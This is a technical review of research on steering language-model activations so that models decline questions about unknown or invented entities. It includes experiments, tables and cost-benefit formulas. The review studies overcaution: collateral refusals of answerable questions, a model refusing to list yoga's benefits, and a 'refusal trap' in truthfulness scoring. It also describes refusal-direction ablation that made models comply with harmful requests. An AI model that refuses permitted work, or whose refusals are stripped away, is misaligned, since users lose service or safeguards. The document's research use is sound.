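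The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. In a model with smooth activation functions, this function equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation lands in with probability zero, and training for a finite number of steps doesn't change this. The result also covers difference-of-means directions, which are computed from the weights. If a vector forces a match at one token, the activations almost surely diverge at the next.

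Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations in three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but it failed at the first token on steered activations for every model and prompt. The tokens that came closest to matching usually spelled out the original prompt, which suggests that steering moved the activations away from that prompt without moving them towards any other.

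The theorem is of limited use in this debate because it covers only exact matches. It applies equally to doses of 0.001 and 400, and to Che and Li's edits within the natural range as well as published steering. Interpretation depends on whether the mismatch affects later layers, and Mishra and colleagues leave the study of near matches to future work.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives an example where the difference does matter. The activations for related concepts, such as the days of the week, lie along a curve. Steering along the curve moves the model's predictions from Monday to Thursday in order, through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering in a straight line cuts across the inside of the curve, and the predictions jump between non-adjacent days. All the familiarity edits described so far follow straight lines. If familiarity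 also has a curved shape, leaving the curve could cause some of their erratic effects at high doses.

A suppressed behaviour can also be recovered while the edited latents stay at the values that suppressed it, as Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) showed in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*. A latent can therefore be an effective control without being the only route to the behaviour. Sometimes the model recovers from steering with no further intervention. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to push Llama 3.3 70B off topic. In 3.8% of cases the model interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and went back to the question while the steering was still active. Smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models did this less often.

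McKenzie and colleagues found 26 latents linked to these recoveries, and setting them to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. A long biography of an invented athlete would leave more room for a restart than an abstention, which usually takes a sentence or two.

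## Is the direction that detects unknown entities the one that causes abstention?

Familiarity steering usually assumes that a direction separating known from unknown names also controls whether the model abstains. Much of the support for this assumption comes from research on harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they built a difference-of-means direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction at every layer and token made the models comply with harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Ferrando and colleagues built on this finding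 and borrowed the paper's weight orthogonalisation method.

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that detects harm by sorting prompts by their content, not by the model's replies, and it turned out to control refusal. This raised the hope that finding a direction that detects a state inside a model is enough to control the behaviour that depends on that state. For entities, adding the direction that detects invented names would then make the model admit ignorance.

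However, they chose their direction by testing which candidates controlled refusal. They computed a candidate at every layer for each of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, so a model with 30 layers and 5 such tokens would have 150 candidates. They kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, while changing little else. Their success shows that one of many detecting directions controls refusal, not that such directions generally do. They also say it is unclear what the direction represents, which might be harm, danger or something harder to name.

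Later work further separates detection from refusal, even for harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as described in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. A jailbreak could suppress a model's refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 categories of refusal. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals about the model's limited capabilities, the category closest to abstention. Even so, steering along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals.

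### Perfect detection in Gemma 2 2B

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a June 2026 preprint, Galeone and colleagues tested the assumption on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked it 100 questions, half about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and half about real ones. A linear probe on the last prompt token separated the two halves with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. They scored each question with a probe trained on the other 99.

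The task was easy, since the length of the name's vector before any layer had run sorted 83% of the entities correctly. But spelling and rarity can't explain everything, because the output of one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993.

They then tried to turn detection into control.

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add the difference-of-means direction between invented and real entities | Fewer refusals and more fabrication |
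| Amplify an SAE latent that fires on 88% of invented entities and no real ones, by up to 50 times | No change in refusals, and two correct answers lost |
| Switch off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguish the two groups | No change |
| Add a direction built from cautious opening words | Fabrication falls from about 70% to about 40% |

The difference-of-means direction is the strongest evidence against the assumption. It also detects invented entities with an AUROC of 1.000, yet adding it makes the model invent more. If its effect reverses with its sign, subtracting it would make the model abstain more, so it would be a usable control with the opposite sign from the one its label suggests. Galeone and colleagues suspect that it captured differences in prompt structure.

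In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that predict wrong answers in seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. They steered along the resulting directions at one layer and one token, at six doses, and corrected no wrong answers in any model. This is limited evidence about abstention because they counted corrections, not abstentions, and steering can't supply a fact that the model never stored. Six of the seven were also base models, which tend not to abstain.

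### Directions built from opening words

The last edit in the table uses a direction from the model's unembedding matrix, not from activations on known and unknown entities. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model's final step multiplies its last activation by the matrix. The dot product of a row and the activation is that token's logit, so adding a token's row to the activation makes the token more likely.

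Galeone and colleagues built two vectors. For each, they averaged the rows for words that typically open one kind of reply, subtracted the average for words that open the opposite kind, and scaled the result to length 1.

| Direction | Words it promotes | Words it works against |
|---|---|---|
| "Detection" | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Abstention | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

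They compared the two directions by their cosine, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the made-up example from the start of this report, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0.8, so the angle between them is about 37 degrees.

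The cosine between the "detection" and abstention directions was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B (an angle of about 83 degrees), 0.13 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.20 in Llama 3.2 1B, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B fell within the same range. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. The measured values are well above chance but far below 1. Galeone and colleagues conclude that models detect ignorance and act on it through largely separate computations.

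The cosine is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because "Unfortunately" is how a model begins to abstain. The "detection" direction is therefore partly an output direction, and the comparison is largely between two lists of words that open cautious replies. The lists overlap: both directions promote "I" and suppress "The", although one promotes "It" and the other suppresses it. If all the rows had the same length and were perpendicular to one another, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Real rows don't meet these conditions, but the calculation shows that a value near 0.12 need not reflect anything about how the model detects invented names.

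It would also explain why the cosine is so stable. Galeone and colleagues used the same words for every model, and the value was nearly identical in Gemma 2 2B before and after fine-tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). They take this as a sign that pretraining fixed the geometry of detection and control. But both directions come entirely from the unembedding matrix, so the result shows only that fine-tuning hardly changed the rows for those words. Fine-tuning could still have changed how earlier layers respond to an unfamiliar name.

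The difference-of-means direction avoids this problem because it comes from activations. Its cosine was −0.06 with the abstention direction and 0.11 with the word-based "detection" direction. So two directions that both detect invented entities almost perfectly are nearly perpendicular to each other. Since no single direction detects unknown entities, measuring one direction's angle to the abstention direction can't show whether the direction that detects them also causes abstention.

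### What the angle can't predict

Galeone and colleagues concluded that a high cosine doesn't mean a behaviour is easy to steer. For contrast, they tested whether Gemma 2 2B wraps its JSON output in code-fence marks. One word-based direction both detected and controlled this, but only because they used the same vector for both. When they built a detector separately from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction, as with fabrication, although the format was easy to steer. Llama is another counterexample. It declined every question about an invented entity without steering, yet its cosine of 0.20, the highest of the four models, is hardly closer to 1 than Gemma's 0.12.

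Directions at wide angles to each other can also have the same effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B, one each from a probe, an SAE latent and direct optimisation. They were between 50 and 81 degrees apart. Steering along any one of them, with a vector no longer than the activation itself, turned most fabricated answers into replies that opened like a refusal.

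Only about a third of those replies became refusals. The others opened cautiously and then gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening, without editing its activations, produced refusals at the same rate, so in Qwen3-1.7B the push seems to do little more than choose the first words. Gemma 2 2B completed the refusal in 87% of cases when the push was longer than the activation and in 30 to 40% when it was shorter. For any direction built from opening words, a change in how a reply starts can overstate the change in what it says.

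Galeone and colleagues propose a mechanism for the gap in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 25, on the Norlandia question, the model gives about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the name, as its next token. The part of the activation perpendicular to the detection direction is about 12 times as large as the part along it, so they argue that copying the name overwhelms the signal. But one-twelfth is a large share for a single direction, since a random one would typically hold about one forty-eighth of the activation's length. The imbalance was even greater for real entities, which the model answers questions about correctly, so it can't by itself explain fabrication.

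### The 15-degree rotation

If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, an obvious compromise is to steer along something in between. Galeone and colleagues turned the "detection" direction towards the abstention direction by an angle θ:

d_rot = cos θ · d_det + sin θ · d_perp

Here d_perp is the part of the abstention direction perpendicular to d_det, computed with the earlier ablation formula and scaled to length 1. For θ = 15°, the weights on d_det and d_perp are 0.966 and 0.259, so the rotated direction stays close to d_det. Its cosine with the abstention direction rises from 0.12 to about 0.37.

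They chose the angle with a sweep on 20 invented and 20 real entities, at the same dose throughout.

| Angle | Invented entities declined (of 20) | Real entities answered correctly (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12 | – |
| 0° (unrotated) | 17 | 20 |
| 15° | 18 | 20 |
| 30° | 17 | 19 |
| 45° | 18 | 19 |
| 60° | 17 | 20 |
| 90° (perpendicular part only) | 16 | 20 |

Every angle beat the unedited model, and scores at different angles differed by one or two questions. The unrotated direction did about as well as the rotated one. Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that 20 questions are too few to distinguish between angles and treat the sweep as a way to choose a candidate.

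They then tested the 15-degree direction on 115 new questions, where it substantially raised abstention on invented entities and produced one false positive. They compared it only with no steering, not with the unrotated direction, so the test shows that steering works but not whether rotation adds anything. On a different set of questions, the unrotated direction had already cut fabrication by about 30 percentage points, so the rotation may have contributed little to the gain on the new questions.

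### The opposite result in Gemma-4

In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka found a similar angle but a very different outcome. Besides the familiarity direction at layer 30, he built an abstention direction at layer 44. For questions about the 84 obscure and invented athletes, he subtracted the average activation when the model answered from the average when it declined.

The cosine between the two directions was −0.14. His familiarity direction points towards known names, so reversing it to match Galeone and colleagues' convention gives +0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of 0.016, so the overlap is small but larger than chance. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* implies that the familiarity direction should control abstention poorly. Yet steering one way along it made the model decline every question about well-known athletes, and steering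 the opposite way made it answer every question about the others.

The abstention direction was the weaker control of the two. Subtracting it halved abstention on the obscure and invented athletes, from 0.73 to 0.36. Adding it raised their abstention by only 0.05 to 0.07, perhaps because they were already close to the ceiling. But adding it also didn't change abstention on well-known athletes, which started at 0.24 and had room to rise. One possible reason is that the contrast used to build the direction included only 23 answered questions, all about unfamiliar athletes. The direction may therefore capture what varies among unfamiliar names and miss what separates them from famous ones.

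Among the obscure and invented athletes, familiarity scores from the middle layers barely predicted which questions the model would decline (AUROC about 0.6), while activations in the late layers predicted it almost perfectly (0.96 to 0.98). Brzezinka therefore expected steering along the familiarity direction to have no effect on this group, but it did. This mismatch between prediction and control is the opposite of the one in Gemma 2 2B.

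A cosine compares two vectors as if they were in the same place, but layers 30 and 44 have a good deal of computation between them. Suppose one of the layers in between measures how far an activation extends along the unfamiliar direction u and adds three times that amount along the abstention direction r:

x_new = x + 3(x·u)r

Even if the familiarity direction u and the abstention direction r are perpendicular, pushing the activation 1 unit along u can move it 3 units along r in later layers. A familiarity direction in the middle layers can therefore strongly control abstention even when its cosine with r is zero. A small cosine shows only that the two directions are not the same vector.

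### What could explain the clash

The experiments differ in almost every design choice. The table also includes the 2024 experiment by Ferrando and colleagues, because they used the same model as Galeone and colleagues.

| | Ferrando and colleagues | Galeone and colleagues | Brzezinka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B, chat | Gemma 2 2B, chat | Gemma-4-12B, chat |
| Contrast | Real entities the model can and can't answer questions about | Invented against real entities, or cautious against confident opening words | Well-known athletes against obscure and invented ones |
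| Token where they read the signal | Last token of the name | Last token of the prompt | Last token of the prompt |
| Layers edited | 15 of 26 | 20 to 25 of 26, for the word-based directions | 30, about two-thirds of the way through |
| Tokens edited | The name and the rest of the prompt | During the reply | Every token, including the reply |
| Size of the push, relative to the activation | About 2 | About 0.2 at each of six layers | Up to 0.39 at one layer |
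| Effect on abstention | Rises to almost 100% | Rises with the word-based direction, falls with the activation-based one | Rises to 100% or falls to zero |

The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because steering with a latent that detects unknown names caused abstention in Gemma 2 2B. Che and Li also lowered abstention in that model by editing along a difference-of-means direction at layer 15. Too small a dose is also an unlikely explanation, because it would weaken an effect without reversing it, and Galeone and colleagues' six pushes add up to more than the activation's length if later layers leave them in place.

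The layer is a more plausible explanation. By layer 20 of 26, a model has few layers left to turn "this name is unfamiliar" into a decision to abstain. An edit there acts almost directly on the choice of words, which favours directions built from words. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 30 of Gemma-4-12B, later layers can still respond to the signal. This would also explain the SAE result, since the latent that had no effect when amplified 50 times is in layer 22, while the latent that worked in 2024 is in layer 15.

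The choice of which questions to contrast may matter just as much. A probe that separates "Norlandia" from France by layer 5 may be detecting an odd name rather than missing knowledge, and the difference of means then also captures whatever else distinguishes the two sets of questions. Ferrando and colleagues face less of this risk because both of their groups contain real entities. Brzezinka mixed real and invented names, so his direction is less clean than theirs, but he included obscure real athletes, so it doesn't detect only invented names.

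The choice of tokens explains less of the difference between the two results, because Galeone and colleagues and Brzezinka both read the signal at the end of the prompt and steered during the reply. Brzezinka also edited the activations at the name's tokens, which could change what later attention heads read from them.

### An experiment that would decide it

The cleanest test would stay within Gemma 2 2B, where the results conflict, and vary one choice at a time. An experimenter would build two difference-of-means directions at the same token, one contrasting invented entities with real ones and the other contrasting real entities the model can answer questions about with real entities it can't. They would add each direction at a middle layer and at a late layer, with the same strength relative to the activation. They would steer only on the prompt, test on new names, and have a judge score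 whole replies.

If both directions raise abstention at layer 15 and neither does at layer 22, the layer explains the conflicting results. If only the direction from real entities raises abstention, at either layer, the problem is the contrast with invented names. If neither direction raises it at either layer, the success of the 2024 latent would need another explanation, such as its much larger dose.

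A further experiment would test whether the familiarity signal acts through a late abstention direction. The experimenter would steer at the middle layer while holding the activation's component along that direction at its unedited value. If abstention no longer rises, the signal acts through that direction, as in the formula with u and r. If it still rises, the signal affects the reply some other way. Brzezinka names this kind of evidence as one way to settle the question in Gemma-4-12B.

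## How often does steering make a model refuse questions it could answer?

A fixed dose can't pick out the questions that deserve an abstention. The edit adds the same vector to LeBron James's activation as to Wilson Brown's, so if d has length 1, both move the same distance along it:

(x + αd)·d = x·d + α

Steering doesn't change the gap in the familiarity signal between known and unknown entities. It helps only when it pushes unknown entities past the point where the model starts to abstain without pushing known ones past it too.

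### When one dose can separate two groups

Take the four made-up players again, and suppose the model abstains whenever a player's position along d is above 9.

| Dose | Invented players | Famous players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 and 7.4 | 1.4 and 2.6 | The model answers all four questions |
| 4 | 10.6 and 11.4 | 5.4 and 6.6 | It abstains on the invented players only |
| 8 | 14.6 and 15.4 | 9.4 and 10.6 | It abstains on everyone |

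Any dose between 2.4 and 6.4 gives the ideal result. Suppose we add a real but little-known player at 6.0, whose birthplace the model knows. The model answers the question about him only if the dose is below 3, so the useful range shrinks to between 2.4 and 3. If he were at 7.0 instead, above one of the invented players, no dose would make the model abstain on both invented players and still answer the question about him.

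In this simple picture, changing the dose is equivalent to moving a detector's threshold, so steering can be no more selective than the signal it uses. If the scores of known and unknown entities followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with the AUROC of 0.874 that Che and Li measured for the known-entity latent could flag about half of the unknown entities while wrongly flagging 5% of the known ones. At the same 5% error rate among known entities, a detector with the unknown-entity latent's AUROC of 0.745 could flag about a quarter of the unknown ones.

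Real models are more complicated, because later layers also use other information, such as how strongly the model recalls a particular fact. But there is some evidence for a threshold. Unsteered Gemma-4-12B declined to describe a minority of the well-known athletes in Brzezinka's study. A familiarity measure from the middle layers, based on how unevenly activity is spread across a layer's units, separated those athletes from the other well-known ones with an AUROC of 0.955 (95% confidence interval 0.878 to 1.000). The model tended to refuse the least familiar of the famous names, so a small push towards "unfamiliar" would presumably make it refuse the next least familiar first. The same kind of measure barely predicted refusals among the obscure and invented athletes, so a single threshold doesn't explain all refusals.

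Steering for truthfulness has the same problem. *IDEEA* (2026) describes a "refusal trap" in which a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by refusing every question, because the judge accepts "I have no comment" as true. In Llama 2 7B, an established method that pushes activations along one constant direction raised the truthfulness score, but refusals rose to 31% of all answers. *IDEEA* largely avoided the trap by grouping activations into clusters and choosing a direction to suit each input.

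Some methods for refusing harmful requests steer selectively. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes one and lists earlier methods that steer only when a trigger detects harm, adjust the dose to each input, or constrain the edit so that it leaves harmless requests almost unchanged. A fixed dose has none of these features, so its side effects have to be measured.

### Two rates to report together

The first rate is the abstention rate on unknown entities, which steering is meant to raise. The second is the collateral refusal rate on known ones:

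collateral refusal rate = (questions answered correctly before the edit and declined after it) / (questions answered correctly before the edit)

The collateral refusal rate is narrower than the over-abstention rate, which counts every refusal of an answerable question, whatever the cause. Suppose an unedited model answers 80 of 100 questions about known entities correctly and 12 incorrectly, and declines 8. After the edit it declines 20, of which it had originally answered 10 correctly, answered 3 incorrectly and declined 7. The over-abstention rate rises from 0.08 to 0.20, while the collateral refusal rate is 10 out of 80, or 0.125. The latter excludes the three wrong answers that became refusals because they are no loss to the user.

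Several of the strongest steering results come only from questions about unknown entities. In Che and Li's re-run, for example, abstention on such questions rose by 46 points. Itai and colleagues measured both abstention and over-abstention, using 128 pairs of real and fictional questions that they had not used to build their direction. In Qwen3-4B, adding the direction raised abstention on the fictional questions in some layers, but it also raised refusals of the real ones in some layers.

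For their charts of how the effect changes with the dose, they chose the layer with the largest effect separately for each rate, so the two curves may describe edits to different layers. They also treated every question about a real entity as answerable, without checking whether Qwen3-4B knew the answer, so some of the extra refusals may have replaced wrong answers.

Neither rate counts correct answers that become wrong, so a study also has to report accuracy on known entities. A judge that accepts refusals as correct would also count most collateral refusals as good answers. Brzezinka's main judge marked about 88% of Gemma-4-12B's refusals as factually correct, which put the model's error rate on real entities at 60%. The error rate was 90% among the entities it answered questions about.

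### A test on 115 questions

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* gives results for invented and real entities in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Galeone and colleagues steered with a word-based direction rotated 15 degrees towards abstention. They fixed the question categories before running any steering experiment, and none of the questions came from the set used to choose the angle.

| Group | Questions | Example | Unsteered | Steered |
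|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented | 30 | The capital of Karvistan | Declines 40% | Declines 73% |
| Plausibly invented | 30 | Who signed the Treaty of Valmora | Declines 13% | Declines 60% |
| Real, well known | 25 | The capital of France | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Real, obscure | 20 | The capital of Nauru | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real, odd-sounding | 10 | The capital of Vanuatu | 60% correct | 60% correct |

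Steering helps most on questions about plausible invented entities. The model declined 4 of these 30 questions without steering and 18 with it. With so few questions, the size of the gain is uncertain, and the 95% interval for the steered rate of 60% runs from about 41% to 77%.

The steered model newly refused one of the 55 real questions, a question about Hieronymus Bosch and *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. Galeone and colleagues call it a borderline case, though the painting is famous. This refusal accounts for the drop from 20 to 19 correct answers in the obscure group.

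One refusal in 55 is 1.8%, but the true rate could be much higher. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the rate p at which one refusal or none would occur only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^55 + 55p(1 − p)^54 = 0.025

Solving for the upper end of the interval gives p ≈ 0.097. The lower end, about 0.0005, is the rate at which one or more refusals would occur only 2.5% of the time. The test is therefore compatible with anything from 1 lost answer in 2,000 to nearly 1 in 10. Collateral refusal is defined only for questions that the unsteered model got right. Counting only those 51 questions gives a rate of 2.0%, with an upper limit of about 10.4%. For the obscure group alone, one loss in 20 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to 25%.

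These intervals account only for chance, and the choice of questions may also make the method look better than it is. Nearly half of the questions about real things were as easy as naming the capital of France. The unsteered model also answered all 20 obscure questions correctly, so they don't cover entities it only half remembers, where a fixed steering strength is most likely to make it refuse questions it could answer. The main check for false alarms was the odd-sounding group, which has only ten questions. The model got four of these wrong both with and without steering, apparently without declining any of them. If so, steering prevented none of the fabrications about these real things, though it prevented many about invented ones.

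At a steering strength of 10 instead of 15, the model refused none of the 55 real questions. It declined 57% of questions about obviously invented entities and 33% of those about plausible invented ones. The true refusal rate on real questions could still be as high as 6.5%, so the data can't show that the lower strength causes fewer of these refusals. Answers to real questions begin to degrade at a strength of about 20, which leaves little room to go above 15.

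The same doses don't work for other models. In tests with 15 invented and 15 real entities per model, a dose of 5 raised the share of invented entities that Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined from about 40% to 93%, without losing any answers about the real ones. Llama 3.2 1B already declined every invented entity, so Galeone and colleagues steered it the other way. At a dose of −1, it fabricated answers about 80% of them and again lost no answers about the real ones. Losing none of 15 answers is still consistent with a true loss rate of up to 22%. These results also use the best dose for each model, so they look better than results from a dose fixed in advance would. Gemma 2 9B resisted the same intervention.

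### How the mix of questions changes the result

Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how often users ask about things that don't exist. Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions, 100 about plausible inventions and 900 about real things that the model would answer correctly. In the 115-question test, steering raised abstention on plausible inventions by 47 points, so it would prevent about 47 fabrications here. At a collateral refusal rate of 1.8%, it would also make the model refuse about 16 of the 900 questions about real things.

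| Out of 1,000 questions | 100 about plausible inventions | 10 about plausible inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications avoided | 47 | 5 |
| Good answers lost at the measured rate (1.8%) | 16 | 18 |
| Good answers lost at the upper limit (9.7%) | 87 | 96 |

With the same model and dose but only 10 questions about invented things in the mix, steering prevents about 5 fabrications and loses 18 good answers. In the first case, about 79% of the model's refusals are of questions about invented things. In the second, only 25% are, so a user of that service who gets a refusal has probably asked about something real.

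The break-even point follows from a simple inequality. Let p be the share of questions about inventions, g the rise in abstention on them, r the collateral refusal rate, and c the harm of a fabrication relative to the loss of a good answer. Steering is worthwhile when

p × g × c > (1 − p) × r

With g = 0.47, r = 0.018 and equal harms (c = 1), steering breaks even when about 4% of questions are about invented entities. If the true collateral refusal rate is 9.7% rather than the measured 1.8%, the break-even share rises to about 17%. At the measured rate, if a fabrication is five times as bad as a lost answer (c = 5), the share falls below 1%. A medical service might reasonably set c much higher than a trivia game would.

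The calculation leaves out questions about real entities that the model would get wrong. In everyday use these may well outnumber questions about invented entities, and turning wrong answers into abstentions would be a benefit of steering. The 115-question test provides little evidence about such questions, since it included only four wrong answers about real entities, all in the odd-sounding group.

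### Fewer correct answers in Qwen3.6-27B

Vicentino tried to improve Qwen3.6-27B's calibration, so that it would answer questions it could answer correctly and decline the others. Steering with a single SAE latent had no effect. Removing 200 latents at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary, changed the model's behaviour by 4 to 8 standard deviations more than removing random sets of 200 did, enough to pass the usual statistical test.

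Vicentino then had another language model, Claude, check whether the answers were correct.

| Known entities | Unedited | 200 latents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 62% | 77% |
| Correct answers | 8% | 0% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and probably consists mostly of refusals. If so, the edited model refused fewer questions about known entities, so its over-abstention rate improved while its correct answers disappeared. Vicentino concludes that the edit induces fabrication. Comparing the edit with random sets showed that these latents matter for the model's behaviour, but not whether the change was for the better.

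The baseline is a reason for caution because the model answered only 8% of questions correctly about entities labelled as known. It had few correct answers to lose, and the labels or the scoring may not suit it. The abstract doesn't explain the low figure or give the number of questions. If there were 100, the fall to zero would be a loss of eight correct answers. The rise in wrong answers is harder to dismiss because it starts from a much larger base.

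### Who bears the refusals

Models refuse some questions even without steering. Brzezinka collected five answers from unsteered Gemma-4-12B about each of 240 real entities, 60 in each of four subject areas.

| Real entities | Share of answers that were refusals |
|---|---|
| Writers | 64% |
| Athletes | 58% |
| Musicians | 52% |
| Cities | 3% |

Overall, the model declined in 533 of 1,200 answers about real entities (44.4%) and in 246 of 400 about invented ones (61.5%), a difference of only 17 points. Brzezinka suspects that caution about biographies contributes to the difference between people and cities. The questions may also contribute, because a model can safely answer "What is this place?" by calling it a town in Poland, whereas "Who is this person?" requires at least a profession.

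A steering strength that suits one subject could therefore be wrong for another. Brzezinka could make the model refuse every request to describe a famous athlete, but did not test steering on any other subject.

Most refusals are about little-known people. The unsteered model declined to describe 81% of obscure real athletes but only 24% of well-known ones. Brzezinka warns of this "coverage-disparity risk" for any system that abstains based on familiarity. The risk is probably greater for people whose press coverage is mostly in smaller languages, since his comparisons of models before and after Polish training suggest that the familiarity signal depends on how much text in the relevant language a model has seen.

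However, many of these refusals prevent a false biography. None of Gemma-4-12B's answers about the least popular tenth of entities were correct, and only 25% of its answers about the most popular tenth were. By the definition above, refusing a question that the model would have got wrong is not a collateral refusal. The refusals are unfair to obscure people whom the model does know something about, and measuring this effect would require checking what the model answers about them when it is prevented from refusing.

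An average rate can hide large differences between kinds of entity. A collateral refusal rate of 5% could mean that the model loses one good answer in 20 for every kind of entity. If the test questions were spread evenly over ten popularity bands, it could also mean that the model loses half of its good answers about the least-known band and none about the others. Separate rates for each popularity band and subject would distinguish these cases, but a test with 55 real questions is far too small to estimate them.

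## Does the effect extend beyond the names of people, films and places?

Almost all the steering results so far come from questions about basketball players, films, songs, cities or Polish athletes, each asked in one language and in a fixed form. Users also ask about drugs and court cases, write in other languages, and want unpublished facts about famous people. There is less steering evidence for questions that differ more from the original setting.

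### Players, films, songs and cities

Che and Li steered Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity latent on 100 questions for each of the four entity types in the original dataset.

| Entity type | Abstained, unedited | Abstained, steered | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 30 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 52 |
| Players | 33 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 47 |
| Cities | 35 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 43 |
| Songs | 34 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 42 |

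The 95% interval for all 400 questions extends about 5.5 points on either side of the average rise. For a quarter of the questions, the margin doubles to about 11 points, so the 10-point gap between films and songs could easily be due to chance.

Ferrando and colleagues selected the latent because it worked on all four of these types, so results on them don't show whether the effect extends to other types. They also list sentences that mention a wider range of entities, on which the latents activate as expected, but these examples show detection, not steering.

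Gemma 2 2B also starts from nearly the same abstention rate for every entity type, whereas Gemma-4-12B rarely declines questions about cities. A similar effect across types in Gemma 2 2B is therefore weak evidence that the effect would be similar across types in Gemma-4-12B.

### From Polish questions to English ones

Brzezinka's familiarity probes kept nearly all of their AUROC when he switched the question between Polish and English but left the name unchanged. They also kept 92 to 100% of it when separating well-known from obscure real names, where they couldn't rely on invented names looking odd.

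In those tests, the probe had already seen every name in the other language, and a classifier with thousands of weights can partly memorise individual names. On unseen names, the Gemma-4 probes reached only 74 to 93% of the performance of probes tested on the same names without a change of language, so new names alone don't explain the drop.

Reporting a drop in AUROC as a percentage of the original score makes the loss look small, because a probe at chance still scores 0.5. Suppose a probe reaches 0.90 within one language. If it fell to chance, it would still keep 56% of that score. If it keeps 74%, its AUROC is 0.67, which is 0.17 above chance instead of 0.40, so it has lost more than half of its useful signal.

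Although Google did not adapt Gemma-4 to Polish, probes on the model scored between 0.001 and 0.034 lower when trained and tested on English questions than on Polish ones. Brzezinka concludes that the limit is Gemma-4's familiarity with the Polish entities, not the language of the question.

The name matters most in the prompt, and it never changed. A language with a different script would change the name's tokens too. A transliterated name might behave like a rare alias. The closest available evidence is the alias test, in which a rare name for the same thing lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by 11.2 points.

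The results above all concern probes. Brzezinka steered only in Polish, along a direction he had fitted to Polish questions, while Ferrando and colleagues steered other models in English. Familiarity steering has therefore worked in two languages, but with a different direction each time. An experimenter could test whether the Polish direction also works in English by adding it to Gemma-4-12B while asking the same questions in English. A judge that reads both languages should score the replies, since a list of Polish phrases would miss every English abstention.

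### Proteins, medicine and law

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) test the widest range of subjects in *Where Confabulation Lives*, a peer-reviewed paper at the language-processing conference EMNLP. They wrote questions in eight categories for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, including definitions of English words, short biographies, the purposes of proteins and the early signs of diseases. Each category includes questions about real, well-known entities, such as insulin, and about entities that are invented or unknown to the model, such as the English word "Brindish". The categories also differ in the form of the answer and in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question.

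They read the activation at layer 14, just before the model writes its first word, and reduced it to two numbers with sparse principal component analysis. This method finds a few axes along which the activations vary most, giving many of the entries a weight of zero. It does not use information about which entities are real. A simple classifier was then trained on labelled examples to separate the two groups using only those two numbers.

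To see whether the signal carries over between categories, they trained a classifier on one category and tested it on another. The table gives the percentage of test questions the classifier sorted correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Tested on | Trained on celebrities | Trained on medical questions | Trained on all other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 98.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
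| French words | 93 | 50 | 97 |
| Celebrities | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Airports | 95 | 50 | 94.5 |
| Medical | 91.5 | 75 | 92.5 |
| Proteins | 99 | 50 | 98.3 |
| Culture | 98 | 58 | 93.1 |
| Legal | 94.5 | 58 | 92.7 |

A classifier trained on celebrities alone correctly sorts at least 91.5% of the questions in every other category, including medicine and law. One trained on medical questions fails on almost every category, and correctly sorts only 75% of medical questions. Classifiers trained on other categories work on medical questions, so the signal must be present in the medical activations. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that the two main axes in the medical questions pick up something other than familiarity. With this method, a medical safeguard built from medical examples alone could work less well than one built from celebrity examples.

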